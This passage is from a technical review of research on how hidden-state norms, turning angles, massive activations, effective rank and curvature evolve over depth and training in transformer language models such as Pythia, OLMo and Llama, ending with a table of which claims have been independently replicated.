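The norms of the MLP weights followed a similar course, peaking between steps 20,000 and 40,000 and then falling. They fell less in larger models and nearly levelled off in the largest. The researchers suspected that weight decay caused the decline. The decline may be smaller in larger models because of their lower learning rates rather than their size. At every step, the optimizer shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Pythia-1.4B has a fifth of the learning rate of Pythia-70M, so weight decay acts on it more slowly.

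Conjecture also found that the LayerNorm gains shrank in the first block and grew in later blocks, roughly in order of depth. Larger gains give later blocks larger inputs, which can make their outputs larger. This supports the proposal in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* that the gains cause the late blocks' larger outputs. Conjecture used only the checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, so it could not see how any of these changes began.

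To test the role of weight decay, McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model and continued from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median size of the coordinates kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. Weight decay therefore causes the overall scale to turn from growth to decline, at least in this model. The largest coordinate, however, levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of falling.

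In the original run, the largest coordinate lost about a fifth of its size even though the norm of the weights that write it rose from 10.8 to 11.5. The ratio of the coordinate's size to that norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The researchers do not know what caused this drop in the ratio.

They have a better explanation for the height of the peak. Suppose that training lengthens the weights by an amount proportional to 1/m per step, where m is the size of the coordinate. The relative growth is then proportional to 1/m², and growth stops when it equals the decay coefficient λ:

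```
c / m_peak² = λ,   so   m_peak = √(c / λ)
```

Quadrupling the decay coefficient should halve the peak, which is close to what they measured when they varied the coefficient. They chose the 1/m rule to fit these measurements, so the agreement is not a test of the rule. But the rule also implies that the weights grow with the square root of training time before the peak, which they observed separately. If the rule applies to larger models, a model trained with Pythia's decay of 0.01 would reach a peak about three times as high as the same model trained with 0.1.

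### Norms over training in OLMo

*Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) measured the norm at each layer of OLMo 7B 0724, an earlier pre-norm model from the Allen Institute, on 500 documents from the Pile. Over training, the norm fell in most of the network, especially in the early layers, and levelled off in the last layer. In the trained model, norms are smaller in early layers than in late ones, as in other model families.

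Because the norm falls by a larger factor in the early layers, it grows more over depth as training proceeds. A fall by the same factor in every layer would mean little, since the overall scale of the residual stream in a pre-norm model is arbitrary. Similarly, in the pre-norm models of Kim and colleagues, near-linear growth of the variance became exponential during training. The normalization in OLMo 7B 0724 has no learned gains, so training must be able to increase this growth through the weights alone.

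Outliers are distributed across layers differently in this model than in Pythia. Merrill found them mainly in the early layers, especially the embedding, where ten coordinates lay outside the range seen at initialization. Each layer after layer 12 had at most one. The ratio of the largest to the median coordinate was also highest in the early layers, so the difference is not due to how outliers were counted. The inverted U across layers in Pythia is therefore not a general feature of pre-norm models.

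### How massive activations settle on a few coordinates

Cancellation at a known scale may explain how a model removes the first token's large norm, but not why the norm becomes large. McClendon and colleagues build on an explanation based on gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. Every later token can attend to the first one, so gradients from all of them accumulate there. Normalization divides the gradient by the vector's norm, so a larger norm weakens the accumulated gradient.

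Removing large coordinates one at a time from the token that attracts the attention reduced the norm of its vector and increased the gradient, while the product of the two stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. The effect on the gradient thus depends on the norm of the whole vector, not on any particular coordinate. This shows what a large norm does to the gradient, but not that training produces large norms because of this effect.

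In Pythia-410m, the three coordinates of the first token's vector that are largest at the end of training are already the three largest at about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through. Their share of the vector's squared norm grows much more slowly, from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. The coordinates of a model's massive activations can therefore be settled early in training, while the shape of the first token's vector is still changing.

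Late in training, a massive activation can seem to grow by one measure and shrink by another. In one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but its ratio to the median coordinate kept rising to about 400 because the median fell faster. Studies that define massive activations by this ratio would report steady growth where Conjecture would report a decline.

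### The last layer's turn keeps growing

Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, followed turning angles over training in Pythia and the first generation of OLMo. They convert the angle θ between the vectors before and after a layer into a displacement:

```
displacement = (1 − cos θ) / 2
```

This is 0 when the vector does not turn and 0.5 when it turns by 90°. Their "jump rate" is the last layer's displacement minus that of the layer before it, multiplied by 100, or zero if the difference is negative. They measured it on 100 passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage:

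| Share of training completed | Pythia 1B | Pythia 12B | OLMo 1B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.03 | 1.10 | 6.06 | 4.94 |
| 40% | 2.79 | 2.23 | 7.84 | 6.40 |
| 60% | 5.37 | 4.55 | 8.84 | 7.63 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 9.11 | 10.3 | 9.14 |
| 100% | 11.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 10.3 |

The last-layer jump grows throughout the measured part of training and ends at similar values in all four models. In Pythia, most of it forms after the first 40% of training. If the second-to-last layer turned the vector by 26° throughout training, the last layer's turn in Pythia 1B would rise from about 29° to 48°. There are no measurements before 20% of training, but the square-root baseline for untrained models predicts no jump, because its smallest turn is in the last layer.

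A turn of 48° is well below the nearly 90° that Liu and colleagues found in Pythia-410m. The final norm may be one reason. Shibata and colleagues take the last vector before this norm, whereas Liu and colleagues used the library's saved states, which may include it. The two studies also used different texts and model sizes.

The number of weight updates seems to affect the jump. Shibata and colleagues trained two 170-million-parameter Llama-style models on the same 100 billion tokens, one in 20,000 large batches and the other in 200,000 small ones. The jump rate was 1.93 in the first and 7.24 in the second. Batch size and the number of updates changed together, so either could be the cause. The number of updates does not determine the jump across families. The OLMo models received about four to five times as many updates as Pythia and ended with nearly the same values.

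The model's output matrix also takes shape too early to explain why the last layer's turn grows. This matrix holds one vector per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the matrix in Pythia reorganizes mainly between steps 512 and about 1,600, roughly the first 1% of training. In Pythia 1B, the jump is still small at 20% of training and grows tenfold afterwards. The early reorganization may still be necessary for the later jump.

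The jump is not necessary for good performance. Shibata and colleagues trained models of three sizes with an added penalty on turns, weighted most heavily toward the last layers. With the best setting of the penalty, the jump rate fell to zero in all three. Average scores on nine tests rose from 47.5 to 48.5 at 170 million parameters, from 55.8 to 56.2 at 1 billion and from 60.2 to 60.8 at 3.4 billion. The gains are small, but the results show that ordinary training produces the large last turn and that the architecture does not require it.

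In the unpenalized 3.4-billion-parameter model, the residual stream also turns slowly through the second half of the layers, as it does in Meta's Llama models. Converted to angles, the turns shrink from about 23° at layer 16 to 13° at layer 27, then grow to a last turn of 32° at layer 30. The model was trained on public web data instead of Meta's data, so a Llama-style design and ordinary training are enough to produce this profile. The penalty reduced the last turn to about 5°.

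### What training changes in the layer Jacobians

Fernando and Guitchounts compared how the residual stream moves through the layers of OLMo 3 7B at step 0, step 471,000 and the last step of pretraining, about 1.41 million.

For each layer, the study measured how much the 64 input directions that the layer stretches most overlap with the output directions it maps them to. A score of 1 means that the two sets coincide, as they do for a symmetric matrix, and a low score means that the layer rotates the directions it stretches most. Two random sets would score about 0.016.

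| Layers | Step 0 | Step 1.41 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 5–19 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 20–31 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The late layers are nearly symmetric before training and stay nearly symmetric after it. Training makes the early and middle layers rotate disturbances more. Near-symmetric late layers in another model family would therefore be weak evidence about learning, and strong rotation in the middle layers would be more informative.

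Some of the early rotation also exists at step 0. The average of 0.64 at that point does not fit the paper's description of every layer after the first as nearly symmetric. Even if the first layer scored almost zero, the next four would average only about 0.80. The early layers probably rotate more because the stream is still short there, so each block's contribution is larger relative to the unchanged vector.

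The low effective rank of the full product of Jacobians is learned, falling from about 326 to 42 during training. The paper describes this as a fall of two orders of magnitude, but it is only about a factor of eight. Two orders of magnitude would fit a comparison between 42 and the effective rank of the last layer alone before training, about 4,006, but that compares one layer with the whole stack.

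The calculation also kept only 512 directions as it multiplied the layers, so the rank of the full product could not exceed 512. This limit affects the untrained model more, because its gains are spread over many directions. The true fall may therefore be larger than eightfold.

Removing the non-normal part of the Jacobians raises the rank in the trained model but has almost no effect at step 0, which further supports the view that training creates the bottleneck. The timing remains uncertain because the only intermediate checkpoint is a third of the way through training, and many changes in Pythia occur within the first 1%.

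### An abrupt early change in Pythia-1.4B

Song and colleagues tracked how representations change from layer to layer during the earliest part of training, using 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. At every layer, they again measured each document's distinguishability and dimension. They then calculated the share of later-layer values that fell in the region where their eight fully trained models end up.

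Between steps 256 and 512, this share rose from almost zero to the vast majority. By step 512, the model had been trained on about one billion tokens, less than 0.4% of its training data.

The way the layers move documents through this region also changed. In untrained networks, a layer tends to repeat part of the previous layer's change in these two quantities. The fitted share is about 29% in the 156 untrained runs and zero in the eight trained models. In Pythia-1.4B, it dropped to near zero between the same two checkpoints. Deviations from the average path stayed roughly the same size before the transition and shrank afterwards.

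Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have hidden the transition, because the later layers' values also lie in the trained region at step 0, although they are still drifting through it. Training first moves them out of the region and then brings them back. Position alone therefore does not distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

Song and colleagues interpret the jump as a phase transition. It is abrupt on the scale of the whole run, but there is no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so the change could be gradual between them. The evidence also comes from one run of one model. Pythia-410m would be a good test of whether the jump recurs, since it has the same number of layers and ten runs with checkpoints at the same early steps.

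### Effective rank across different texts

Other studies of training keep the layer fixed and compare the vectors of different texts. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, did this for OLMo 2 and Pythia. They took the last token's vector from each text and calculated the effective rank of the set. This does not measure how vectors change from layer to layer or from token to token within a text.

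The rank collapses while the learning rate is rising at the start of training, then expands by a factor of two to three, and later contracts again. Both families show this sequence, and in Pythia it appears at sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In OLMo 2 7B, the rank expands and contracts further late in training, after these three phases.

The sequence also appears at intermediate layers, so it is a change in the whole network. But it does not explain how the middle layers come to have a higher dimension than those at either end. Explaining that would require comparing the layers with one another at each checkpoint.

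To look for a cause, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear model. It went through the same phases when some outputs were much more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were outputs. When either condition was removed, the final contraction disappeared. Language models meet both conditions, because word frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of the residual stream. The same explanation could therefore apply to every model family, but an experiment on a linear model cannot confirm that it does.

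Even when effective rank is low, the information a model needs to answer questions can lie mostly outside the directions with the most variance. In Pythia-1B, keeping only the ten highest-variance directions reduced accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 84% to 23%, about the level of guessing. Removing only those ten left accuracy at 85%. In OLMo 2 7B, keeping only the top ten reduced accuracy from 97% to 16%, while removing them made little difference.

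### Curvature along the text

Some training studies measure curvature along the text, from one token to the next within a single layer. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes the difference between the vectors of neighboring tokens and measures the angle between successive differences. Unrelated vectors of equal length give an angle of 120°, because each token's vector enters two successive differences with opposite signs. Unrelated steps from one layer to the next give 90°, so the two kinds of curvature are not comparable.

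Their study covers 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, with 1,000 sentences as input. Early in training, the layers have similar curvature and entropy, a measure of how evenly the token vectors in a sentence spread over different directions. After about step 4,000, layers 4 to 15 have lower curvature and entropy, while the embedding, the first three layers and the last layer keep higher values. The spread between layers grows, but the clustering method always returns two groups, so it does not show that there are exactly two.

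The split between the middle and the ends resembles the pattern in turning angles over depth, but massive activations may account for much of the split. The method includes the first token. In a ten-token sentence whose token vectors are unrelated, making the first vector 30 times as long as each of the others lowers the entropy from 2.3 to less than 0.1. Massive activations are large in Pythia's middle layers and small at the ends, and in Pythia-410m the coordinates that carry them settle at about step 4,000. The split in Pythia-1B appears in the same part of the network and at a similar point in training.

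The first token could also affect curvature. When its vector is very long, the first angle is close to 90° instead of 120°. In a sentence of ten tokens, this lowers the average of the eight angles by almost 4°. The middle half of the layers in Pythia-1B differ by only about 3.4° in curvature late in training. Repeating the analysis without first tokens would show how much of the separation remains.

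*Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that, as Pythia trains, entropy and curvature fall most in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly change after the initial phase. If its measurements also include first tokens, they have the same weakness.

### What recurs across random seeds

The clearest results on seeds concern massive activations. McClendon and colleagues compared the three largest coordinates at the first token, or whichever token attracts the attention, in three runs of Pythia-410m:

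| Run | Coordinates, largest first |
|---|---|
| Original | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

Massive activations recur across seeds, but no two seeds share a dominant coordinate. This is what chance would produce, since two random choices of three coordinates out of 1,024 overlap less than 1% of the time. The number of dominant coordinates, the layer where they first appear and the token position also vary between seeds.

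Van der Wal and colleagues found that seeds broadly agreed in accuracy, in the linguistic information that simple classifiers can extract from the vectors, and in the timing of changes in the weights. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, were exceptions and had spikes in training loss. Runs with similar accuracy still often chose different answers to individual questions, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

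Models from different families also behave similarly during training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints, some from models that are not transformers. In all the models, predictions first came to follow the frequencies of single words, then those of longer word sequences. But the study concerns outputs, and models with similar outputs can have different trajectories.

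Conjecture's *Addendum* provides early, indirect evidence on whether the patterns recur across seeds. It compares Pythia models trained on the full dataset with models trained on a deduplicated version. Weight norms and the distribution of values in the residual stream looked nearly the same, often down to the order of the blocks. However, the researchers judged this by eye, and they changed the data instead of only the seed.

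No one appears to have published profiles of typical residual norm, step length or turning angle across the Pythia seeds. It is therefore unclear whether the final jump rate is higher in Pythia 1B (11.2) than in Pythia 12B (10.0) because of model size or chance.

The measurement would be cheap. The script that Liu and colleagues used for Pythia already saves the norm, the step and the turning angle at every layer. Running it on 19 checkpoints of all 50 small Pythia models would take 950 runs, none with more than 410 million parameters. Three changes would make the results easier to interpret:

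- Record the last block's output before the final norm.
- Report medians and treat first tokens separately.
- Show the two unstable 410-million-parameter runs on their own.

The result would show how much each pattern varies between seeds, but not whether the variation comes from the starting weights or from the way documents are packed into batches, because the seed changes both in these runs. Testing Stanford's GPT-2 small models would add a second family and show whether seeds could account for any of the gap between the two growth factors published for that size, 1.21 and 1.111.

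### Before and after instruction tuning

The large last turn remained after instruction tuning in the one model where researchers have compared it before and after. Shibata and colleagues fine-tuned their 3.4-billion-parameter model on examples of instructions and answers, and its jump rate changed only from 5.21 to 5.14. In the version trained with the penalty, the jump rate stayed at zero, so the tuning didn't create the pattern either.

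Effective rank across texts changes during post-training. Li and colleagues tracked it through the three stages that turned Llama 3.1 8B into the Allen Institute's Tülu 3.1 8B. The rank rose during training on example answers, rose again during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Comparing only the base and final models would have shown only the net change.

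Comparisons by Csordás and colleagues in Llama 3.1 70B and by Hu and colleagues in Qwen2.5 suggest that further training has small effects on movement over depth. In Fernando and Guitchounts' comparison, the Gemma 4 model is instruction-tuned, while the Llama and OLMo models are base models. These models all share the bottleneck, so it is not limited to base models, but tuning could explain some of the differences between Gemma and the other two.

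Full profiles of norm, relative step and turning angle before and after tuning also appear to be missing. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 are all available in base and tuned versions, so the comparison requires no training. It should first use the same plain text for both versions and then the chat format, because the chat format adds special markers at the start of the text. These markers could change where massive activations occur, which would make a difference in formatting look like an effect of tuning.

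## Findings that rest on one or two models

Papers on trajectories often cite one another's findings as facts about transformers in general, even when the evidence comes from one or two models. Some results already described also rest on few models. Researchers have traced norm growth to the weights only in GPT-2 XL, and Fernando and Guitchounts measured the bottleneck across the full stack in only three models. There is more reason to doubt that a pattern generalizes if it failed to appear in a second model than if nobody has looked for it elsewhere.

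### Continuity, speed and density in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, report that individual coordinates of the residual stream change continuously over depth, and that activations speed up and grow denser. They show data only from Llama 3.1 8B, though they mention similar preliminary results for Gemma 2. They recorded the last token of 1,000 short WikiText-2 passages at the input to every attention and MLP sublayer, which gives 64 vectors per passage. The series ends before the last MLP writes to the stream, so it misses part of any last-layer jump.

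Each coordinate's values at neighboring sublayers are strongly correlated across passages. Most of the correlations are above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and they rise with depth. The researchers who measured this found it unexpected because the architecture does not favor any particular set of axes. But along any axis, each sublayer adds to the old value instead of replacing it. If every sublayer adds unrelated values of equal variance, as in the square-root baseline, the correlation across sublayer l is √(l/(l + 1)), which is 0.71 at the first sublayer, 0.82 at the second and 0.95 at the tenth. An untrained model should therefore show both the high correlations and the rise.

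*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) provides a rough test of continuity in another family. In Qwen2.5-3B, predicting that the next layer's vector will equal the current one gives an average error of about 25% of the vector's length. Whole vectors therefore change gradually in this model too, but the test doesn't show whether individual coordinates do.

Speed in Llama 3.1 8B is fairly constant in the early layers and rises most steeply in the last third. The cosine between successive vectors also rises with depth, so the turning angles shrink while the steps get longer. Both can happen because the norm grows faster than the steps do. Kumar and colleagues found that the norm grows 8.8-fold between layers 4 and 28 of this model, so steps at a right angle to the stream could become four times as long and still turn it less. "Acceleration" correctly describes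 absolute speed in this model, but not the change in direction, which slows with depth. The rise in absolute speed does replicate, since Lombardo and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2.

The evidence that the residual stream becomes denser is weaker. Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate's average value and saw that most start small and grow. If every coordinate simply became 8.8 times as large, the plot would look denser even though the values were no more evenly spread. The participation ratio, (Σh_i²)² / Σh_i⁴, would distinguish uniform growth from a more even spread, because it measures how many coordinates carry substantial weight and doesn't change with scale.

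They also report that the mutual information between neighboring sublayers falls in the early layers while the correlations rise, and suggest that the model shifts toward simpler, linear relationships. Mutual information measures any statistical dependence, linear or not. For normally distributed values, it always rises with the correlation, from 0.51 at a correlation of 0.8 to 1.16 at 0.95. The formula in their paper adds up probability densities without multiplying by the size of each grid cell. Densities shrink as values spread out, so norm growth alone could lower the result.

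### Orbits and self-correction

*Transformer Dynamics* also claims that coordinates trace "unstable periodic orbits" and that trajectories correct themselves after a disturbance. For the first claim, the researchers plotted each coordinate's value against its gradient over depth and counted how many full turns the curve's direction makes. The average was 10.74, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layer order.

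The number of circles is not evidence of orbits, because a random walk produces nearly the same number. In a plot of gradient against value, a point moves right when the gradient is positive and left when it is negative, so any fluctuating series tends to circle clockwise. If the steps are independent and normally distributed, and the gradient is the average of the steps on either side, the direction turns by about 64° per sublayer on average, which makes about 11 circles over 64 sublayers. Shuffling removes these circles too, because it breaks the link between a value and its gradient.

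*Transformer Dynamics* tested self-correction on a single short prompt by replacing the stream's vector at a chosen layer with points from a two-dimensional grid and tracking how later layers moved it. The full paper reports good recovery at layers 7, 15 and 23, and poor recovery at layer 0 and at layer 31, which is the last layer and leaves almost no room for recovery. The conference version, which calls the result preliminary, instead reports a pull back toward the starting state at layers 0 and 7 but not at later layers. The two versions therefore disagree about layer 0 and the middle of the network. Repeating the test on a hundred prompts would show which description is right for Llama 3.1 8B, before anyone tries it on another family.

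### How close the path is to linear

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, propose a simple equation for the whole path. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into pieces of 50 tokens, ran several thousand through GPT-2 medium, and followed the last token of each. The equation predicts a vector τ layers ahead:

```
x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ)
```

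R(t) holds the main axes of the cloud of vectors at layer t, Λ stretches the cloud along those axes, and w is random noise. The variance of the noise is α·exp(λ(t+τ)), so it grows exponentially with depth. The researchers repeated the analysis on four other models:

| Model | Does the equation fit? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Yes, λ = 0.18 | First layers |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes, λ = 0.27 | First layers |
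| Mistral 7B | Yes | First layers and last layer |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Yes | First layers and last layer |

The equation has the same form in both models, but the typical size of the noise grows by about 9% per layer in GPT-2 medium and 14% in Llama 2 7B.

Part of the fit follows from how the researchers built the map. It sends each axis of the old cloud to the axis of the same rank in the new one and scales it to match that axis's length. The predicted cloud therefore has the same spread about the origin as the real one in every direction, whatever the layers do, so it is unsurprising that a linear classifier could hardly tell predicted vectors from real ones (46% to 61% accuracy).

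The size of the noise also depends only on the predicted layer, not on how many layers the prediction skips. If the map tracked individual tokens well, predictions that skip fewer layers should be more accurate. The noise may therefore mostly reflect the size of the cloud at each layer. If so, the noise grows exponentially because the residual norm grows. That would also explain why the rule fails in a GPT-2 model with random weights, where the norm should grow much more slowly. Dividing the noise by the size of the cloud at the predicted layer would test this.

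Sarfati and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning causes the anomaly in the last layer, but Shibata and colleagues found a large last turn in models that had only been pretrained. The final norm could also be the cause. Sarfati and colleagues write that their trajectories leave it out, but they use the library's saved states, whose last entry can include it. However, they report no such anomaly for Llama 2 7B, which also has a final norm, and this counts against the norm as the cause. A later conference abstract, *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, describes an analysis of these paths in "various LLMs" without naming the models.

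Kayal and Dashti tested linearity in seven models, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. For each of 57 exam subjects, they fitted one linear map to the transitions between all neighboring layers. In every model, the map explains about 99% of the next vector in the interior layers and much less at both ends. In Qwen2.5-3B, it explains none of the first transition and 73% of the last.

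Most of that 99% arises because the state changes little from one layer to the next. Kayal and Dashti compared the map with a guess of no change on five subjects, and the average error was 19% for the map and 25% for the guess. In squared terms, the map accounts for only about 40% of the change between layers. The poor fit at the ends does not prove that those layers are nonlinear, because they may follow a different linear map from the interior layers.

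Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, fitted a separate map for every layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each vocabulary item, he averaged the vectors at all positions in 25,000 Wikipedia articles where that item comes next, which gave 25,268 average trajectories in Pythia-160M. He reduced each vector to 16 components and compared a linear map with a quadratic one, which also includes products of components. The quadratic map predicted all 12 layer transitions in Pythia-160M and all 24 in Pythia-410M better than the linear map did.

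Quemy then found that most of this apparent nonlinearity comes from the shape of the data cloud. He built an artificial flow whose steps are exactly linear, apart from added noise, in all 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M. When the flow was reduced to 16 components, the quadratic map still outperformed the linear map, by 88% of its margin on the real data. For example, suppose that every vector has the form (x, x²), and that a layer adds a tenth of the second coordinate to the first. The layer is linear, but in the first coordinate alone its step is 0.1x², which is quadratic. When Quemy replaced the real cloud with a bell-shaped one, which has no such bend, the quadratic map never outperformed the linear map.

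Across the 12 transitions of Pythia-160M at full width, the median nonlinear share of the step is 3.4% for average trajectories and 17% for individual vectors, where it ranges from 2% to 25%. Averaging over contexts removes much of what a layer does in response to a particular context, so the title's claim holds better for individual tokens than for the average trajectories that most of the paper studies. No one appears to have made the same comparison outside Pythia.

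Quemy's simulations also count against Sarfati and colleagues' assumption that the noise is independent from layer to layer. When he drew new noise at every layer, the simulated tokens had only 53% of the real spread in the middle of the network. When each simulated token instead kept one real token's deviations along the whole path, the spread was 93% to 119% of the real spread before the final transition. Part of the apparent noise therefore consists of lasting differences between tokens.

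### Which ranks tokens keep

Quemy also ranked tokens by four properties and measured how stable the ranks are across layers. Two of the properties are direction, measured by a token's cosine with the average direction of all tokens, and density, measured by the distance to its tenth-nearest neighbor.

| Property | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Kept | Kept |
| Local density | Kept | Kept |
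| Norm | Scrambled (−0.17) | Partly kept (+0.47) |
| Participation ratio | Partly reversed (−0.59) | Partly kept (+0.59) |

The ranks in direction and density also persist on text from the Pile. The scrambling of norm ranks did not replicate even within the study, so it should not be cited as a property of transformers or of Pythia. In Pythia-160M, the participation ratio reverses only at the last saved state, which includes the final normalization, so the normalization may cause the reversal.

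Word frequency could explain part of the stability in density. An average over five occurrences is much noisier than one over a thousand. Quemy estimates the noise at 40% of the typical distance between tokens for the rarest items and 2% for the most common. Each item's average uses the same occurrences at every layer, so sampling noise alone can place a rare item far from its neighbors throughout the network. Using the same number of occurrences for every item would remove this effect.

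The stable ranks do not mean that tokens gather in dense regions. If tokens did gather there, their steps would tend to point toward higher density. Quemy found that 48% of steps do, about the same as the 49% he got after pairing each step with another token's density gradient.

### Speed and curvature as signs of correctness

A more practical claim is that the shape of a trajectory reveals whether an answer is correct. Damirchi and colleagues tested this with speed, acceleration, two kinds of curvature and other measures in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on four benchmarks. Speed was the best predictor, but no measure worked consistently across the benchmarks. The results were even less consistent in Qwen, although the researchers chose their rules with access to the correct answers. According to the paper's text, every measure in Qwen fell well below the model's own accuracy except on one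 benchmark, but according to a caption, speed beat the model.

The researchers therefore trained a small recurrent network to read the full step vectors, including their directions. On Llama, a network trained on ARC-Challenge science questions reached 82% on that benchmark and averaged 79% on eight others, compared with 75% and 70% for a linear classifier on the middle layer. This result supports reading the steps with a trained network, but it is not evidence for speed or curvature themselves.

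A later test from the same institute did not reproduce the advantage. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a linear classifier on one layer chose the right answer to 68.6% of ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 62.2% for the network that reads steps. The classifier led by only 0.9 points on benchmarks that neither method had trained on. The two papers may score answers differently, so their percentages are hard to compare, but the order of the methods reversed. The later paper's explanation is that a step is hard to interpret without knowing where it starts. Its own method, which adds limited information about position, beats both the classifier and the step-reading network.

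Other papers use similar measures. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024) averages the hidden states of an answer's tokens at each layer, then uses the step lengths and turning angles of the resulting path to judge whether the answer is correct. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (2025) applies the same measures to individual steps of written reasoning.

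Any such signal of correctness could reflect the difficulty of the question instead of the quality of the answer. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) found that predictors of correctness did much worse when they were used to rank right and wrong answers to the same question. That study follows vectors over generated text, but the same comparison would be a good test for speed and curvature over layers.

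### Curvature as a sign of meaning

*Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) claims that trajectories bend in response to emotional, moral and other meaning. Manson tested Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B on 20 sets of prompts, each with a neutral sentence and four variants, such as practicing a delivery "repeatedly", "nervously" or "desperately". He compared curvature and speed over depth between the neutral sentence and each variant, measuring lengths by their effect on next-token scores.

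Average curvature hardly differs between neutral sentences and their positive or negative variants. In Llama, it is 0.9% higher for strongly negative variants, and in Gemma it is slightly lower for strongly positive ones. The main analysis takes the absolute difference from the neutral sentence at every token and layer. Any change of wording makes this difference positive, so the relevant test is whether stronger wording makes it larger. Of eight comparisons across the two models, two were statistically significant, those for curvature and speed in Llama with positive variants.

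Manson acknowledges that he did not compare his results with synonym swaps, scrambled prompts or random weights, or test whether curvature affects what the models write. "Desperately" may also differ from "nervously" in frequency or in how the model splits it into tokens. Replacing words with equally common synonyms would show how much curvature changes when the meaning stays the same.

Manson's curvature, like kinematic curvature, depends on the scale of the stream, so the difference between Llama and Gemma may not reflect the shape of their paths. Llama's curvature is about 2,000 times Gemma's, which Manson interprets as stronger bending. His formula also divides by the square of the speed, which may explain much of the negative correlation he found between curvature and speed.

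### Which claims have had a second test

In the table, "failed" means someone tested for the pattern and did not find it, and "not tried" means no one appears to have published a test.

| Claim | Models behind it | Independent replication | Cheapest decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates change continuously | Llama 3.1 8B | Held for whole vectors in Qwen2.5-3B; not tried for coordinates | Same correlations with random weights |
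| Absolute speed rises with depth | Llama 3.1 8B | Held in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 | Plot speed and turning angle together in more families |
| Activations grow denser | Llama 3.1 8B | Not tried | Participation ratio at each layer |
| Coordinates follow orbits | Llama 3.1 8B | Not tried | Same count with random weights |
| Trajectories correct themselves | Llama 3.1 8B | Not tried; the two versions of the paper disagree | Same test on 100 prompts |
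| Linear path with independent, growing noise | GPT-2 medium, Llama 2 and 3.2, Mistral 7B | Independence of the noise failed for average trajectories in Pythia-160M | Divide the noise by the size of the cloud |
| Tokens keep their rank in direction and density | Pythia-160M and 410M | Not tried | Same number of occurrences for every token |
| Norm ranks are scrambled | Pythia-160M | Not tried independently; failed in Pythia-410M in the same study | Repeat on the ten seeds of each size |
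| Individual steps are less linear than average ones | Pythia-160M | Not tried | Same comparison in one Qwen2.5 model |
| A fixed rule on speed or curvature reveals correctness | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B | No independent test of these rules; inconsistent across benchmarks in the original study | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
| A network that reads steps beats a one-layer classifier | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B | Failed on ARC-Challenge, in a test from the same institute | Run both methods with one scoring rule |
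| Curvature reflects emotional or moral meaning | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 3B | Not tried; mostly not significant in the original study | Swap in equally common synonyms |
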